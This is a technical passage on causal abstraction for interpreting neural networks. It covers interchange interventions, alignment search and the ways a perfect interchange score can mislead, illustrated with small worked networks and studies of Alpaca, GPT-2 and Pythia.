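Beckers and Halpern think that some useful abstractions are not strong. In one of their examples, the low-level model describes an object by its velocity v, height h and mass m, and the high-level model describes it by its kinetic energy ½mv² and its potential energy 9.81mh. Neither model has any equations linking its variables. Setting only the mass to a positive value still leaves every pair of energies possible, given the right velocity and height, so the derived map sends this intervention to the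 empty one. But if all three quantities are 1, the energies are 0.5 and 9.81, and doubling the mass doubles both. Strong abstraction fails because the empty intervention would leave them unchanged.

Setting mass and velocity together doesn't work either. The derived map sends this intervention to one that sets only kinetic energy, but changing the mass also changes the potential energy. Beckers and Halpern therefore allow only the empty intervention and interventions that set velocity, height and mass together. The result is a τ-abstraction, which they call sensible and useful.

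This restriction is reasonable because the high-level model can't be expected to predict how a change in mass affects the energies. That effect depends on the object's velocity and height, which the model leaves out. We can see this from the state map before comparing any predictions, and it applies to every value of the mass. The drawback is that the energy model can't be used to predict what happens when the mass changes.

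Another of Beckers and Halpern's repairs is harder to justify. The low-level model has three independent binary variables, and the high-level variables are X1 OR X3 and X2 OR X3. Setting X3 to 0 maps to the empty intervention but can change both high-level variables. They obtain a τ-abstraction by allowing only interventions that include X3 ← 0. This excludes the low-level model's undisturbed behaviour, so the high-level model describes a system with X3 fixed at 0. Similarly, a researcher who kept one unit of a network switched off in every test would have an abstraction of the altered network, not the original.

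In the two-copy network, suppose we read S from H1 and allow only interventions that set the inputs and interventions that set the hidden units jointly to (0, 0) or (1, 1). The algorithm, already an exact transformation under these interventions, is also a τ-abstraction. If we also allow interventions that set Y, the allowed interventions cover every high-level intervention, which is enough for strong abstraction as Lorenz and Tull define it.

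One can defend this restriction by noting that the hidden units never differ when the network runs undisturbed, whatever the algorithm predicts. But the same τ-abstraction holds if we read S from H2, from H1 AND H2, or from H1 OR H2, because these differ only in the states we excluded. The abstraction therefore supports the claim that the pair carries S when its members agree, but gives no reason to say that H1 carries S.

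Now suppose a researcher allows H1 to be set only together with C ← 0. The algorithm passes again, since H1 does determine the output when C = 0. Setting H1 together with C ← 1 involves the same variables and has an equally clear counterpart. The only reason to exclude it is that the prediction fails, so the restriction is merely convenient. It would be harmless if the researcher claimed only that H1 carries S when C = 0.

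Xia and Bareinboim propose a general rule that leaves less room for such choices. They allow every high-level intervention and exactly those low-level interventions that set one or more whole groups, to any values. They prove that each of these low-level interventions has a high-level counterpart, and that every high-level intervention is the counterpart of at least one of them. If a modeller finds the resulting set unsuitable, Xia and Bareinboim suggest revising the groups or how the state map sorts their values, rather than dropping the problematic interventions.

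Under this rule, if H1 and H2 form the group for S, we must also allow setting them to (1, 0), and the algorithm fails for the same reason it did when we allowed H1 ← 1 on its own. One fix is to give the intermediate variable four values, one for each state of the pair. Xia and Bareinboim show that keeping all the values of each group distinct always gives a valid abstraction, but here the result is hardly simpler than the network.

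The rule also excludes some interventions that have a clear high-level meaning. In another of their examples, a law passes only if both branches of a government vote yes, and the high-level variable records whether both do. Forcing one branch to vote no sets that variable to 0, whereas forcing one to vote yes has no high-level counterpart because the other may still vote either way. Xia and Bareinboim consider it inconsequential to leave out interventions on part of a group, since interventions on whole groups already cover every high-level intervention. This is reasonable for their aim of predicting high-level effects, but not for claims about single units, because interventions on part of a group are the ones that distinguish H1 from H2.

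### Which actions count as setting a high-level variable

When very few interventions are allowed, even the meaning of the high-level variables is undetermined. In Xia and Bareinboim's alarm example, the eight combinations of earthquake, smoke and alarm are equally likely. If only the empty intervention is allowed, the model in which disasters don't affect the alarm is an exact transformation under any state map that gives its four states probabilities of 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8. There are 1,120 such maps, including one that uses the low-level smoke variable as the high-level alarm. Strong abstraction rules this out by requiring a low-level counterpart for every high-level intervention.

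Even with a fixed state map and plenty of interventions, we need a rule for deciding which actions count as setting a high-level variable. Jørgensen and colleagues list four requirements that such a rule might be expected to meet:

- If an action has the same effects as an intervention in the model, it counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted effects.
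- Whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions the modeller considers.
- An action that creates dependencies absent from the model's graph does not count as an intervention.

They prove that any rule meeting all four requirements agrees with the circular rule on every action that affects the modelled variables. Under the circular rule, no experiment can refute a model, so a useful rule must break at least one requirement. The derived map breaks the first. In the copying model, X1 ← 0 has the same effect as setting both variables to 0 in the independent model, but the derived map does not treat them as the same intervention.

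Jørgensen and colleagues also consider counting only the simplest actions that set a variable to the required value. Their example has six positions, numbered 1 to 3 on the left and 4 to 6 on the right. Odd positions give a reward of +1 and even ones a reward of −1. Someone who picks a position at random gets +1 two-thirds of the time if it is on the left and one-third if it is on the right. A model in which the side causes the reward predicts the same chances when we send someone to one side.

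Whether the prediction is right depends on how we define the simplest action. If the simplest action is the least specific one, sending someone left means choosing evenly among positions 1, 2 and 3, and the prediction holds. If the simplest action is the one that takes the fewest steps, the person goes to position 2, the closest to the start, and always gets −1. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that the measure of simplicity has to come from outside the model.

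The same choice arises in the two-copy network if we read S as H1 OR H2. We can then set S to 1 by overwriting H1 alone or both units. If the simplest intervention is the one that overwrites the fewest units, we set H1 alone, and the algorithm fails when A = B = 0 and C = 1. If we allow only values that the two units take together on some input, we have to set both, and the algorithm passes.

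## Interchange interventions, the narrower set tested on neural networks

Researchers who test an algorithm against a trained network usually run the network on a second input and copy part of its internal state into a run on the first, instead of choosing the internal values themselves. This operation is called an interchange intervention. Interchange interventions are a much smaller set than the interventions Beckers and Halpern's definitions allow, but the reason for the restriction does not depend on whether the algorithm's predictions are correct.

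### Copying values from one run into another

Suppose an alignment assigns a group of units G to a variable S of the algorithm. One test has four steps:

1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the network on the source and record the values of the units in G.
3. Run the network on the base, but overwrite the units in G with the recorded values. All later units follow their usual equations.
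4. Compute S in the algorithm on the source, run the algorithm on the base with S fixed at that value, and compare the two outputs.

In the two-copy network, suppose the base is (0, 0, 1), the source is (1, 1, 0), and G contains both hidden units. Both units are 1 on the source. Copying these values into the run on the base changes the output from 1 to 1 − H2 = 0. In the algorithm, S is 1 on the source, and fixing S at 1 while C = 1 gives 1 XOR 1 = 0, which matches the network's output.

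Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the outputs match. Write N(b; G ← s) for the network's output on base b when G has its values from source s, and A(b; S ← s) for the algorithm's output after the corresponding operation. Then

accuracy = (number of tested pairs (b, s) with N(b; G ← s) = A(b; S ← s)) / (number of tested pairs).

If the network outputs a score for each possible answer, the state map first turns these scores into an answer, usually the one with the highest score.

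An algorithm with several intermediate variables S1, …, Sk needs a separate group of units for each, and each variable can have its own source. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, average over every choice of a base and k sources from the n possible inputs:

accuracy = (1 / n^(k+1)) × Σ [N(b; G1 ← s1, …, Gk ← sk) = A(b; S1 ← s1, …, Sk ← sk)].

The sum runs over all b, s1, …, sk, and the square bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise.

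When the base and all the sources are the same input, copying changes nothing. Geiger and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction* that accuracy on these cases alone is the same as input-output accuracy, which measures only whether the network and the algorithm give the same ordinary output. Testing internal structure requires cases where at least one source differs from the base.

### The 64 pairs of the two-copy network

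The two-copy network has eight inputs and therefore 64 base-source pairs. For comparison, add a third hidden unit, H3, that also computes A AND B but has no connection to the output. H3 always has the value of S and never affects anything. The scores depend on which units we take to carry S:

| Units copied | All 64 pairs | The 24 pairs where S differs |
|---|---|---|
| H1 and H2 | 64 (100%) | 24 (100%) |
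| H1 alone | 52 (81.25%) | 12 (50%) |
| H2 alone | 52 (81.25%) | 12 (50%) |
| H3 alone | 40 (62.5%) | 0 (0%) |

S is 1 on two inputs and 0 on the other six, so it differs between base and source on 2 × 6 + 6 × 2 = 24 of the 64 pairs. On the other 40, each hidden unit already has the value we copy into it, and S doesn't change in the algorithm either. The outputs match automatically on these pairs, so even the inert unit H3 scores 62.5%.

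Copying both H1 and H2 from the source makes the network output the source's value of S when the base has C = 0, and 1 minus that value when the base has C = 1. The algorithm's equation, S XOR C, gives the same result. Copying H1 alone has the right effect when C = 0 and no effect when C = 1. Half of the 24 pairs have a base with C = 1, so copying H1 alone fails 12 tests. Copying H2 alone fails the other 12.

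The claim that H1 and H2 together carry T = B XOR C, the rival algorithm's intermediate variable, also fails the test. When the base has A = 0, copying has no effect under the rival algorithm, and the output stays at C. The network's output matches this only if the source has S = 0, as it does in 24 of these 32 pairs. When the base has A = 1, the rival algorithm outputs the source's T, which matches the network's output in 16 of 32 pairs. The rival therefore scores 40 out of 64, no better than the inert unit.

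### How many interventions this covers

An intervention that copies k variables from separate sources involves k + 1 inputs, so n possible inputs give n^(k+1) cases. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues use a version of the matching-pairs task with three shapes in place of the bits 0 and 1. Each of the four positions holds one of the three shapes, so there are 3^4 = 81 inputs. This gives 6,561 base-source pairs for copying one intermediate variable and 531,441 cases for copying both from separate sources. A computer can run all of these tests, and their hand-built network passes every one.

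For larger tasks, researchers have to sample base-source pairs. Wu and colleagues studied Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, on the task of deciding whether a price lies between two bounds. The three amounts in each prompt range from 0.00 to 9.99 dollars in one-cent steps, and the bounds are 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart. This allows about 250 million combinations of amounts, and therefore about 6 × 10^16 base-source pairs.

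Even the full set of interchange interventions would be tiny compared with all the interventions one could perform. The 64 pairs for the two-copy network set its two hidden units only to (0, 0), in 48 cases, or (1, 1), in 16, but a program could set these real-valued units to any point in the plane. Alpaca has 4,096 real numbers at each layer for each word or word fragment, and any finite number of copied states leaves almost all of that space untested. Geiger and colleagues also define recursive interchange interventions, which copy values from a run that already contains copied values. These add more cases, but the total is still finite with finitely many inputs and a fixed depth of recursion.

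Recent papers state their results relative to the pairs tested. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines an algorithm as a causal abstraction of a network if the outputs match for every pair in a given dataset. According to *PLOT* (2026), high accuracy supports an alignment on the pairs evaluated but does not by itself establish an exact or constructive abstraction. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) looks for sets of inputs in which every pair passes. If we take H1 alone to carry S, the four inputs with C = 0 form such a set. The six inputs with S = 0 form a larger one, but only because S never changes within it, so no test could fail. The size of a consistent set is therefore poor evidence unless the high-level variable varies within it.

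### Exact agreement with a partial state map

Geiger and colleagues connect these tests to the exact theory by generalising the definition of an exact transformation. They allow both the state map and the intervention map to be partial, so some low-level states may have no corresponding high-level state. Beckers and Halpern require a total state map, and with such a map the algorithm was not a strong abstraction of the two-copy network, no matter how the map computed S from the hidden units.

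For interchange interventions, Geiger and colleagues build the state map from the network's runs. The map sends the values that the units in G take on each input to the value that S has in the algorithm on the same input. It is undefined for values of G that no input produces. In the two-copy network, this yields the original state map, which gives S no value when H1 and H2 differ.

The construction can fail before any copying, because no state map exists if two inputs produce the same values in G but the algorithm gives S different values on them. The rival algorithm fails this way. The inputs (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both set the hidden pair to (0, 0), but T is 0 on one and 1 on the other.

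Even with a partial map, Geiger and colleagues count it as a failed match if an allowed intervention puts the network into a state with no counterpart. So we still have to specify which interventions are allowed. For the two-copy network, we allow choosing any of the eight inputs and then leaving the hidden pair alone, setting it to (0, 0), or setting it to (1, 1). As we have seen, the algorithm is an exact transformation of the network relative to this set. The score of 64 out of 64 reflects the same agreement, since the 64 pairs carry out all of these interventions and only these.

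We can't get this set by applying Beckers and Halpern's derived intervention map to the partial state map. Their map depends on every low-level state compatible with an intervention. An intervention on the inputs alone is compatible with states in which H1 and H2 differ, and these states have no high-level counterpart. If such states prevent an intervention from having a match, then running the network on an input is no longer an allowed intervention. If we ignore them, all the remaining states compatible with H1 ← 1 also have H2 = 1, so H1 ← 1 counts as S ← 1. The algorithm then fails, because setting H1 alone does not have the same effect as setting S.

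When an algorithm has several intermediate variables, interchange intervention accuracy can be perfect even if the transformation isn't exact. An exact transformation requires every high-level variable to match, but interchange intervention accuracy compares only the final outputs. Suppose an algorithm adds three numbers by first computing X + Y and then the total, and the network has a separate group of units for each. Copying the values of the X + Y units from another input should also make the total's units represent the new total, but a matching final output doesn't guarantee that it does.

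Lorenz and Tull call a perfect match under copying an interchange abstraction. They prove that it is a constructive abstraction restricted to values that arise from inputs, and that it yields an exact transformation relative to interchange interventions. Their definition requires a match for every way of copying separate groups from separate sources. So if an algorithm has two intermediate variables and researchers test only one at a time, a score of 100% does not establish an interchange abstraction.

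### Copying along new directions

In many trained networks no group of individual units corresponds to a high-level variable. A distributed interchange intervention handles this with a change of coordinates. It rotates the activations of the base run and the source run into new coordinates, copies some of the new coordinates from source to base, and rotates the result back. If R is the rotation, P keeps only the coordinates to be copied, and h(b) and h(s) are the activations on base and source, the new activations are

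R⁻¹( (1 − P) R h(b) + P R h(s) ).

Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. A network computes X1 AND X2 from two bits, but its two hidden units, Y1 and Y2, hold the bits in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees:

- Y1 = 0.94·X1 + 0.34·X2
- Y2 = −0.34·X1 + 0.94·X2

The output unit undoes the tilt, adds the two bits, and outputs 1 if the sum is 2.

Suppose we copy only X1 from the source (1, 0), with hidden state (0.94, −0.34), into the base (0, 1), with hidden state (0.34, 0.94). The algorithm then has X1 = 1 and X2 = 1, so it outputs 1. In the network, copying only the unit Y1 gives the hidden state (0.94, 0.94). The output unit recovers a sum of about 1.77 from this state and outputs 0, so the test fails. If we first undo the tilt, the hidden states become (0, 1) for the base and (1, 0) for the source. Copying the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), which becomes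 (1.28, 0.60) when we restore the tilt. The recovered sum is now 2, and the network outputs 1, matching the algorithm.

Researchers don't know the right rotation for a trained network in advance, so in distributed alignment search they freeze the network and train the rotation to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's. The score partly reflects how extensively they searched, which is one source of false positives.

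Wu and colleagues used an extended version of the method, which also learns how many coordinates each variable needs, to compare four algorithms for Alpaca's price task:

- one checks whether the price is above the lower bound and passes the result on as a single bit;
- one stores a bit for each of the two bounds;
- one stores the midpoint between the bounds;
- one stores the whole interval.

All four algorithms solve the task perfectly, so comparing their answers with Alpaca's would not distinguish them. The two that store bits scored at or above 0.85, Alpaca's own accuracy on the task, while the other two peaked at about 0.72. Random rotations scored about 0.50 for the first two and about 0.60 for the others. These baseline scores are well above zero because, as with the inert unit H3, copying often should not change the answer.

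In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to the fourth of its twelve layers, algorithms that keep the three numbers separate had high accuracy. By the eleventh, the network had computed the sum and these algorithms no longer fitted. In the layers between, algorithms that had already added two of the numbers reached only intermediate accuracy. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that these layers represent different quantities on different inputs, so none of these simple algorithms alone describes them exactly.

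### The case for values the network really produces

Pîslar and colleagues point out that the theory of causal abstraction does not specify which interventions to evaluate. They repeat an argument for copying values that appears in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, which is that the input and the algorithm together determine what a copied value means. If we copy the hidden pair from (1, 1, 0), it stands for S = 1, because the algorithm computes S = 1 on that input. We know this before we see the output, so we can't reinterpret the intervention afterwards to rescue a failed prediction. This avoids the circular rule that Jørgensen and colleagues warned about.

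A freely chosen value may not correspond to any value in the algorithm, unlike one copied from a run on another input. For example, a common alternative to copying is to replace an activation with its average over all inputs. In the two-copy network, each hidden unit averages 1/4. Setting both units to 1/4 when C = 0 produces an output of 1/4, which is neither of the algorithm's answers, and no value of S corresponds to this intervention.

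Setting units to arbitrary values may also produce behaviour that never otherwise occurs. The output unit of the two-copy network computes ReLU(H1 − C) + ReLU(C − H2), where the hidden units H1 and H2 are themselves ReLU units and so can't normally be negative. If we set both to −1 while C = 0, the first term is 0 and the second is 1, so the output is 1. A researcher who expected values below 0 to act like S = 0 would have predicted 0 and might reject the algorithm, although this output is not evidence of how the network computes its answers. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives the same reason for copying values. Copying sets components only to values they would actually take, unlike adding noise or fixing them at constants.

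This argument is strong for claims about how the network processes inputs in a given range, but weaker for claims about inputs outside that range, because those may produce internal values that nobody has tested.

Restricting the values also leaves researchers free to choose the inputs. Mueller and colleagues note that the choice of source input largely defines the task. One of their tasks uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". If the source sentence replaces a name with a random one, the test measures whether the model prefers the correct name to a random name, not whether it produces the correct name. They therefore fix the source inputs for each sentence in the benchmark. The choice of inputs can greatly affect the result, as in the two-copy network, where copying H1 alone passes all 32 tests if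 every base has C = 0.

Copied values can also form combinations that no input produces, even though each value occurs naturally. Copying H1 from (1, 1, 0) and H2 from (0, 0, 0) sets the hidden pair to (1, 0). Copying H1 alone can do the same, because H2 keeps its value from the base. All 12 failures of H1 come from such mixed states. If we accepted only internal states that some input produces, we would have to discard these failures and would have no evidence against the claim that H1 carries S by itself. Testing claims about single parts therefore sometimes requires unnatural combinations.

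The Alpaca study has the same problem at the level of the algorithm. One of its successful algorithms stores one bit for whether the price is above the lower bound and another for whether it is below the upper bound. No price can fail both conditions. But if the base has a price that is too high and the source has one that is too low, copying the first bit from the source into the base makes both conditions fail. The algorithm still answers "no", but no ordinary prompt shows what the network does in that state.

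*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that such combinations are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. One input puts the units at (r, 0) and another puts them at (0, r). Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough pairs of inputs, the same happens for every shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes, because in such a box every value of one coordinate occurs with every value of the others. The inputs of the matching-pairs task have this property, because the two pairs vary independently and any result for one can occur with any result for the other.

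Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in language models. They repeated Wu and colleagues' method and two other common kinds of intervention, and in each case the altered states differed from natural ones by more than natural states differ from each other. In the Alpaca experiment, a training penalty that keeps altered states close to natural ones reduced the difference without lowering accuracy.

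They do not conclude that the original findings are wrong, because a deviation can be harmless. For example, if the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix W and the deviation v satisfies Wv = 0, then v doesn't change the result. But the separate products that make up Wv can be large and still cancel, so a deviation that doesn't affect a claim about what the layer computes can still undermine a claim about which connections compute it.

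## What a high interchange score can miss

Four kinds of error are possible even with a perfect interchange score. The network and the algorithm may behave differently at internal values that no input produces. Intermediate variables may be wrong even when the output is right, because the score compares only outputs. Units outside the alignment may affect the output. Finally, the alignment map, the function that converts a layer's activations to new coordinates before copying, may be flexible enough to make almost any algorithm fit.

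### Values that no input produces

In the two-copy network, copying H1 and H2 together scores 100%, but it only sets the pair to (0, 0) or (1, 1). Suppose we instead set the pair to each of its four possible values, once with C = 0 and once with C = 1.

| H1, H2 | Output when C = 0 | Output when C = 1 | Value of S that gives these outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
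| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

The algorithm's output, S XOR C, always changes when C changes, but the network's output doesn't depend on C in the mixed states (1, 0) and (0, 1). Whatever value of S we assign to each mixed state, the algorithm's output differs from the network's for one of the two values of C, so 2 of the 8 cases fail. A state map that also used C could fix the outputs, but then changing C would change S, which never happens in the algorithm.

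Testing on new inputs can't reveal these failures, because the 64 base-source pairs already cover every possible input. Finding them requires intervening with values that the network never produces on its own.

The failures don't count against the claim that the network computes S XOR C through this pair on its eight inputs, but they do matter for predicting what happens when a unit is missing. If we fix H1 at 0 on (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), the pair is at (0, 1) and the output is 0 both times, which the algorithm can't reproduce with either value of S. Experimenters often create such states when they remove single parts to find out what they contribute.

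Nor are the mixed states harmless in Grant and colleagues' sense, since they change how the output responds to C.

### Intermediate variables that nobody compares

Suppose the two-copy network again has the inert hidden unit H3, and the algorithm has a second intermediate variable, D, which copies S and has no effect on Y. If we align D with H3, the outputs match for all 8³ = 512 choices of a base, a source for S and a source for D.

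The algorithm is still wrong about the network. Setting S changes D in the algorithm, but copying H1 and H2 from another input doesn't change H3, because H3 gets its value directly from A and B. If we copy only H1 and H2 and then read H3, it disagrees with D in the 24 of 64 cases where S differs between base and source.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) concludes for this reason that even a perfect interchange score does not prove that a causal abstraction holds. The remedy is to read every later variable after each intervention, not only the output. This requires a state map for those variables, which researchers don't need if they only copy activations and check the output.

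For variables on the path to the output, the output provides some check. If the algorithm computed Y from D instead of S, copying H3 alone should change the output whenever S differs. Copying H3 alone never changes the output, so that version of the algorithm would fail 24 of 64 tests.

### Unmapped variables that are not inert

The earlier algorithm outputs S when C = 0 and 1 − (A AND B) when C = 1. S is read from H1, and H2 is left unmapped. Copying H1 gives the right output on all 64 pairs. Since H2 is unmapped, copying it should not change the output, but it does on 12 of the pairs.

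Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues write that treating the excluded parts of a system as irrelevant makes a strong empirical claim, and that most existing error measures assume this claim without testing it. They recommend testing it by intervening on the unmapped variables as well. In their benchmark, only causal measures that included this test reliably separated valid explanations from invalid ones.

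An effect in such a test shows that the unit belongs in an account of the mechanism's parts. It doesn't show that the algorithm is a wrong summary, because a short algorithm may be meant to leave out intermediate steps. Finding no effect doesn't prove that the unit is irrelevant, since other parts of a language model can compensate when one is removed.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations can pass the usual tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of their networks has two hidden layers of three units and computes the XOR of two inputs. For two XOR algorithms with different intermediate logic gates, they searched for sets of units, with ranges of activation standing for 0 and 1, that gave a perfect interchange score. They found 159 such alignments after discarding redundant ones, including at least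 one for each algorithm.

They also searched in the other direction, starting from subnetworks. They tested whether each subnetwork still computed XOR with the rest of the network removed, and 85 did. For each of these, they looked for ways to label the units as logic gates so that every unit's activation agreed with its label, given the labels of the units feeding into it. They found an average of 535.8 labelings per subnetwork, about 45,500 in total. Comparing intermediate values on ordinary inputs therefore doesn't single out an algorithm.

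As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of labelled subnetworks rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

These counts overstate the conflict somewhat. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they propose the same algorithm and differ only in where they locate it. But H1 and H2 both carry A AND B, so an explanation that locates it in H1 doesn't contradict one that locates it in H2. The more serious problem is that two different algorithms fit one network perfectly.

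They suggest that this may not matter to people who only want to predict and control the network. One of their suggestions for people who do need a unique explanation is to require a causal justification for every excluded part. This requirement would rule out subnetworks whose missing parts affect the output, but it would not necessarily decide between two algorithms that describe the same units.

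### Alignment maps that can fit any algorithm

The alignments in the XOR network used simple ranges of activation. Researchers who work with larger networks usually rotate the activations first, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a rotation, or even a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers may use any reversible map on each layer, every algorithm for a task matches every network perfectly under interchange interventions. The theorem has five assumptions:

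- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations, so it loses no information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible output can be reached from some activations.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to assign one to each variable of the algorithm, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

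The proof proceeds layer by layer. Since the activations identify the input, a map can put the value of the algorithm's variable in one coordinate and keep everything else in the spare coordinates. Copying that coordinate from another run creates new combinations. The map has to turn each combination back into activations, and we are free to choose ones that make the network produce the algorithm's answer.

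We can carry out a small version of this in the two-copy network. The rival algorithm with T = B XOR C failed there because the hidden pair does not contain enough information to determine T. Now add two units that store A and B and connect to nothing. Together with C, which feeds into the output directly, they identify the input. Define a map with the coordinates T, A, B and C. In ordinary runs T equals B XOR C, and the hidden pair has its usual values. When copying changes T, let the map set the hidden pair by two rules:

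- If A = 1, flip both hidden units. This flips the output, as the rival predicts.
- If A = 0, set the pair to (0, 1) when C = 0 and to (1, 0) when C = 1. The output stays at C, as the rival predicts.

Each combination of coordinates corresponds to a different state of the layer, so the map is reversible. The rival scored 40 out of 64 before and now scores 64, although the connections to the output are the same, because the map performs the rival's computation.

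Sutter and colleagues also show that researchers can find such maps by training. For language models, they used sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. They trained a reversible neural network as the alignment map for Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm aligned perfectly with randomly initialized models of every size. It also aligned, though less accurately, with the two smallest fully trained models, which never learn the task. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so these results show that flexible maps can succeed even where the theorem gives no guarantee.

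In another experiment, they trained a small network so that its second layer encoded the intermediate variables of one algorithm, then tested that algorithm and an alternative that solves the same task. With linear maps, the first algorithm scored 100% and the alternative about 75%. When they trained a network on the alternative instead, the alternative scored 100% and the first algorithm about 65%. With a non-linear map, the difference almost disappeared in both cases, so they could no longer tell from the score which algorithm they had trained into the network.

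On a version of the matching-pairs task, an algorithm whose only intermediate variable stores the first item stayed near 50% with every kind of map, including flexible ones. After further experiments, Sutter and colleagues attributed this to the limited capacity of their map, since the first item seemed to be present in the activations.

One response is to limit the map's complexity. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance. This suggests that linear maps capture something real about the model. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this intuition into an argument, and they know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. Allowing only linear maps requires independent evidence that the network encodes the variable linearly, and not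 all variables are encoded that way. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle.

Limiting the map also does not prevent the other three kinds of error. The failures at mixed states, the mismatch between D and H3, and the effect of H2 all arose when we read the units directly, without changing coordinates.

Another response is to test the map on inputs that weren't used to find it. Sutter and colleagues tested on new sentences, but the names in them also appeared in the training sentences. When they tested with different names, they found no alignment for the untrained 410-million-parameter model, even using a complex map. For the trained model, a non-linear map still gave perfect alignment, and a linear one gave reasonably good alignment. They note that the theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data.

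This is good evidence that testing on new names exposes maps that rely on particular names, although it comes from one layer of one model on one task. Such testing would not expose a map that follows a general rule. The map we built for the rival algorithm, for example, works on every input, so it would also pass a test on held-out inputs.

### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

Even a linear map can make an unused part of a network look important. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that outputs its input x. Its three hidden units are (x, 0, x), and the output is 2 times the second plus the third. Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first also varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is 0 on every input.

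If the base is 1 and the source is 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Copying along the diagonal between the first two units instead moves both by the same amount and gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2·2 + 1 = 5. The interchange test succeeds although the third unit has not changed.

The two tests agree because, in a linear network, copying along a direction changes the output by the difference between source and base along that direction, multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. This product is 4 × 1 = 4 for the third unit and 4/√2 × 2/√2 = 4 for the diagonal. For the diagonal, the difference comes entirely from the disconnected unit and the sensitivity entirely from the dormant one.

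Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using pairs of sentences that differ only in the order of the two names. They used distributed alignment search to find a single direction that would make the model prefer the wrong name. They searched both the residual stream, which is the running sum of the layers' outputs, and the hidden units of the eighth layer's feed-forward block, which earlier researchers had found to contribute little to the task.

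| What they copied | Average fall in preference for the correct name | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden units of the block | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A fall of 100% means that the model no longer prefers either name on average. Copying the single direction in the block removed almost half of the preference, while copying the entire block, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened it. Removing the part of the direction that has no connection to the output greatly shrank the effect of copying it. At least three quarters of the dimensions in the block are disconnected in this way, so a search can use many of them.

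The direction changed only 4.2% of answers, so it would not have had a high interchange score. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also satisfy it. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

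The small network supports the first point. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if we rotate its hidden layer, the diagonal takes over the role of the third unit, and the distinction between real and illusory directions becomes arbitrary. They add that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

The most useful evidence for judging a constitution claim about the block is the experiment that copied the whole block. It sets the hidden units to values they really take together, and it shows that the block as a whole does not pass on the order of the names. A defender of the claim could say that the block contains two signals that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because, they argue, nearly every feed-forward block between two communicating components would then have to contain such a pair.

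Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that the problem can arise without disconnected or dormant directions. Suppose a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects, and we add a unit that records the subject's gender but connects to nothing. The model behaves exactly as before. Yet with a suitable linear map, copying "gender" from a sentence about a woman into one about a man changes the verb from "is" to "are". They call this a parasite feature, which links a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output.

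The algebra shows why linear maps can do this so easily. Copying one coordinate of a reversible linear map changes the base activations to

h(b) + (r · (h(s) − h(b))) w,

where r is the direction from which the map reads the coordinate and w is the direction in which it writes the change. Suppose the first of two activations records gender and the second controls the verb, which is plural when that activation is positive. A man gives (−1, −1) and a woman gives (1, −1), so both get a singular verb. Let r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Copying from the woman to the man adds 2·(1, 1), which gives (1, 1) and a plural verb.

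A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, whereas a general linear map can read along r and write along a different direction w, as long as r · w = 1. Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can always create a parasite feature if the gap between the two groups of inputs along the reading direction is large enough compared with the spread within each group. They prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions. Because a rotation can't amplify the difference between the groups, that difference has to be large compared with the activations' range along the steering direction.

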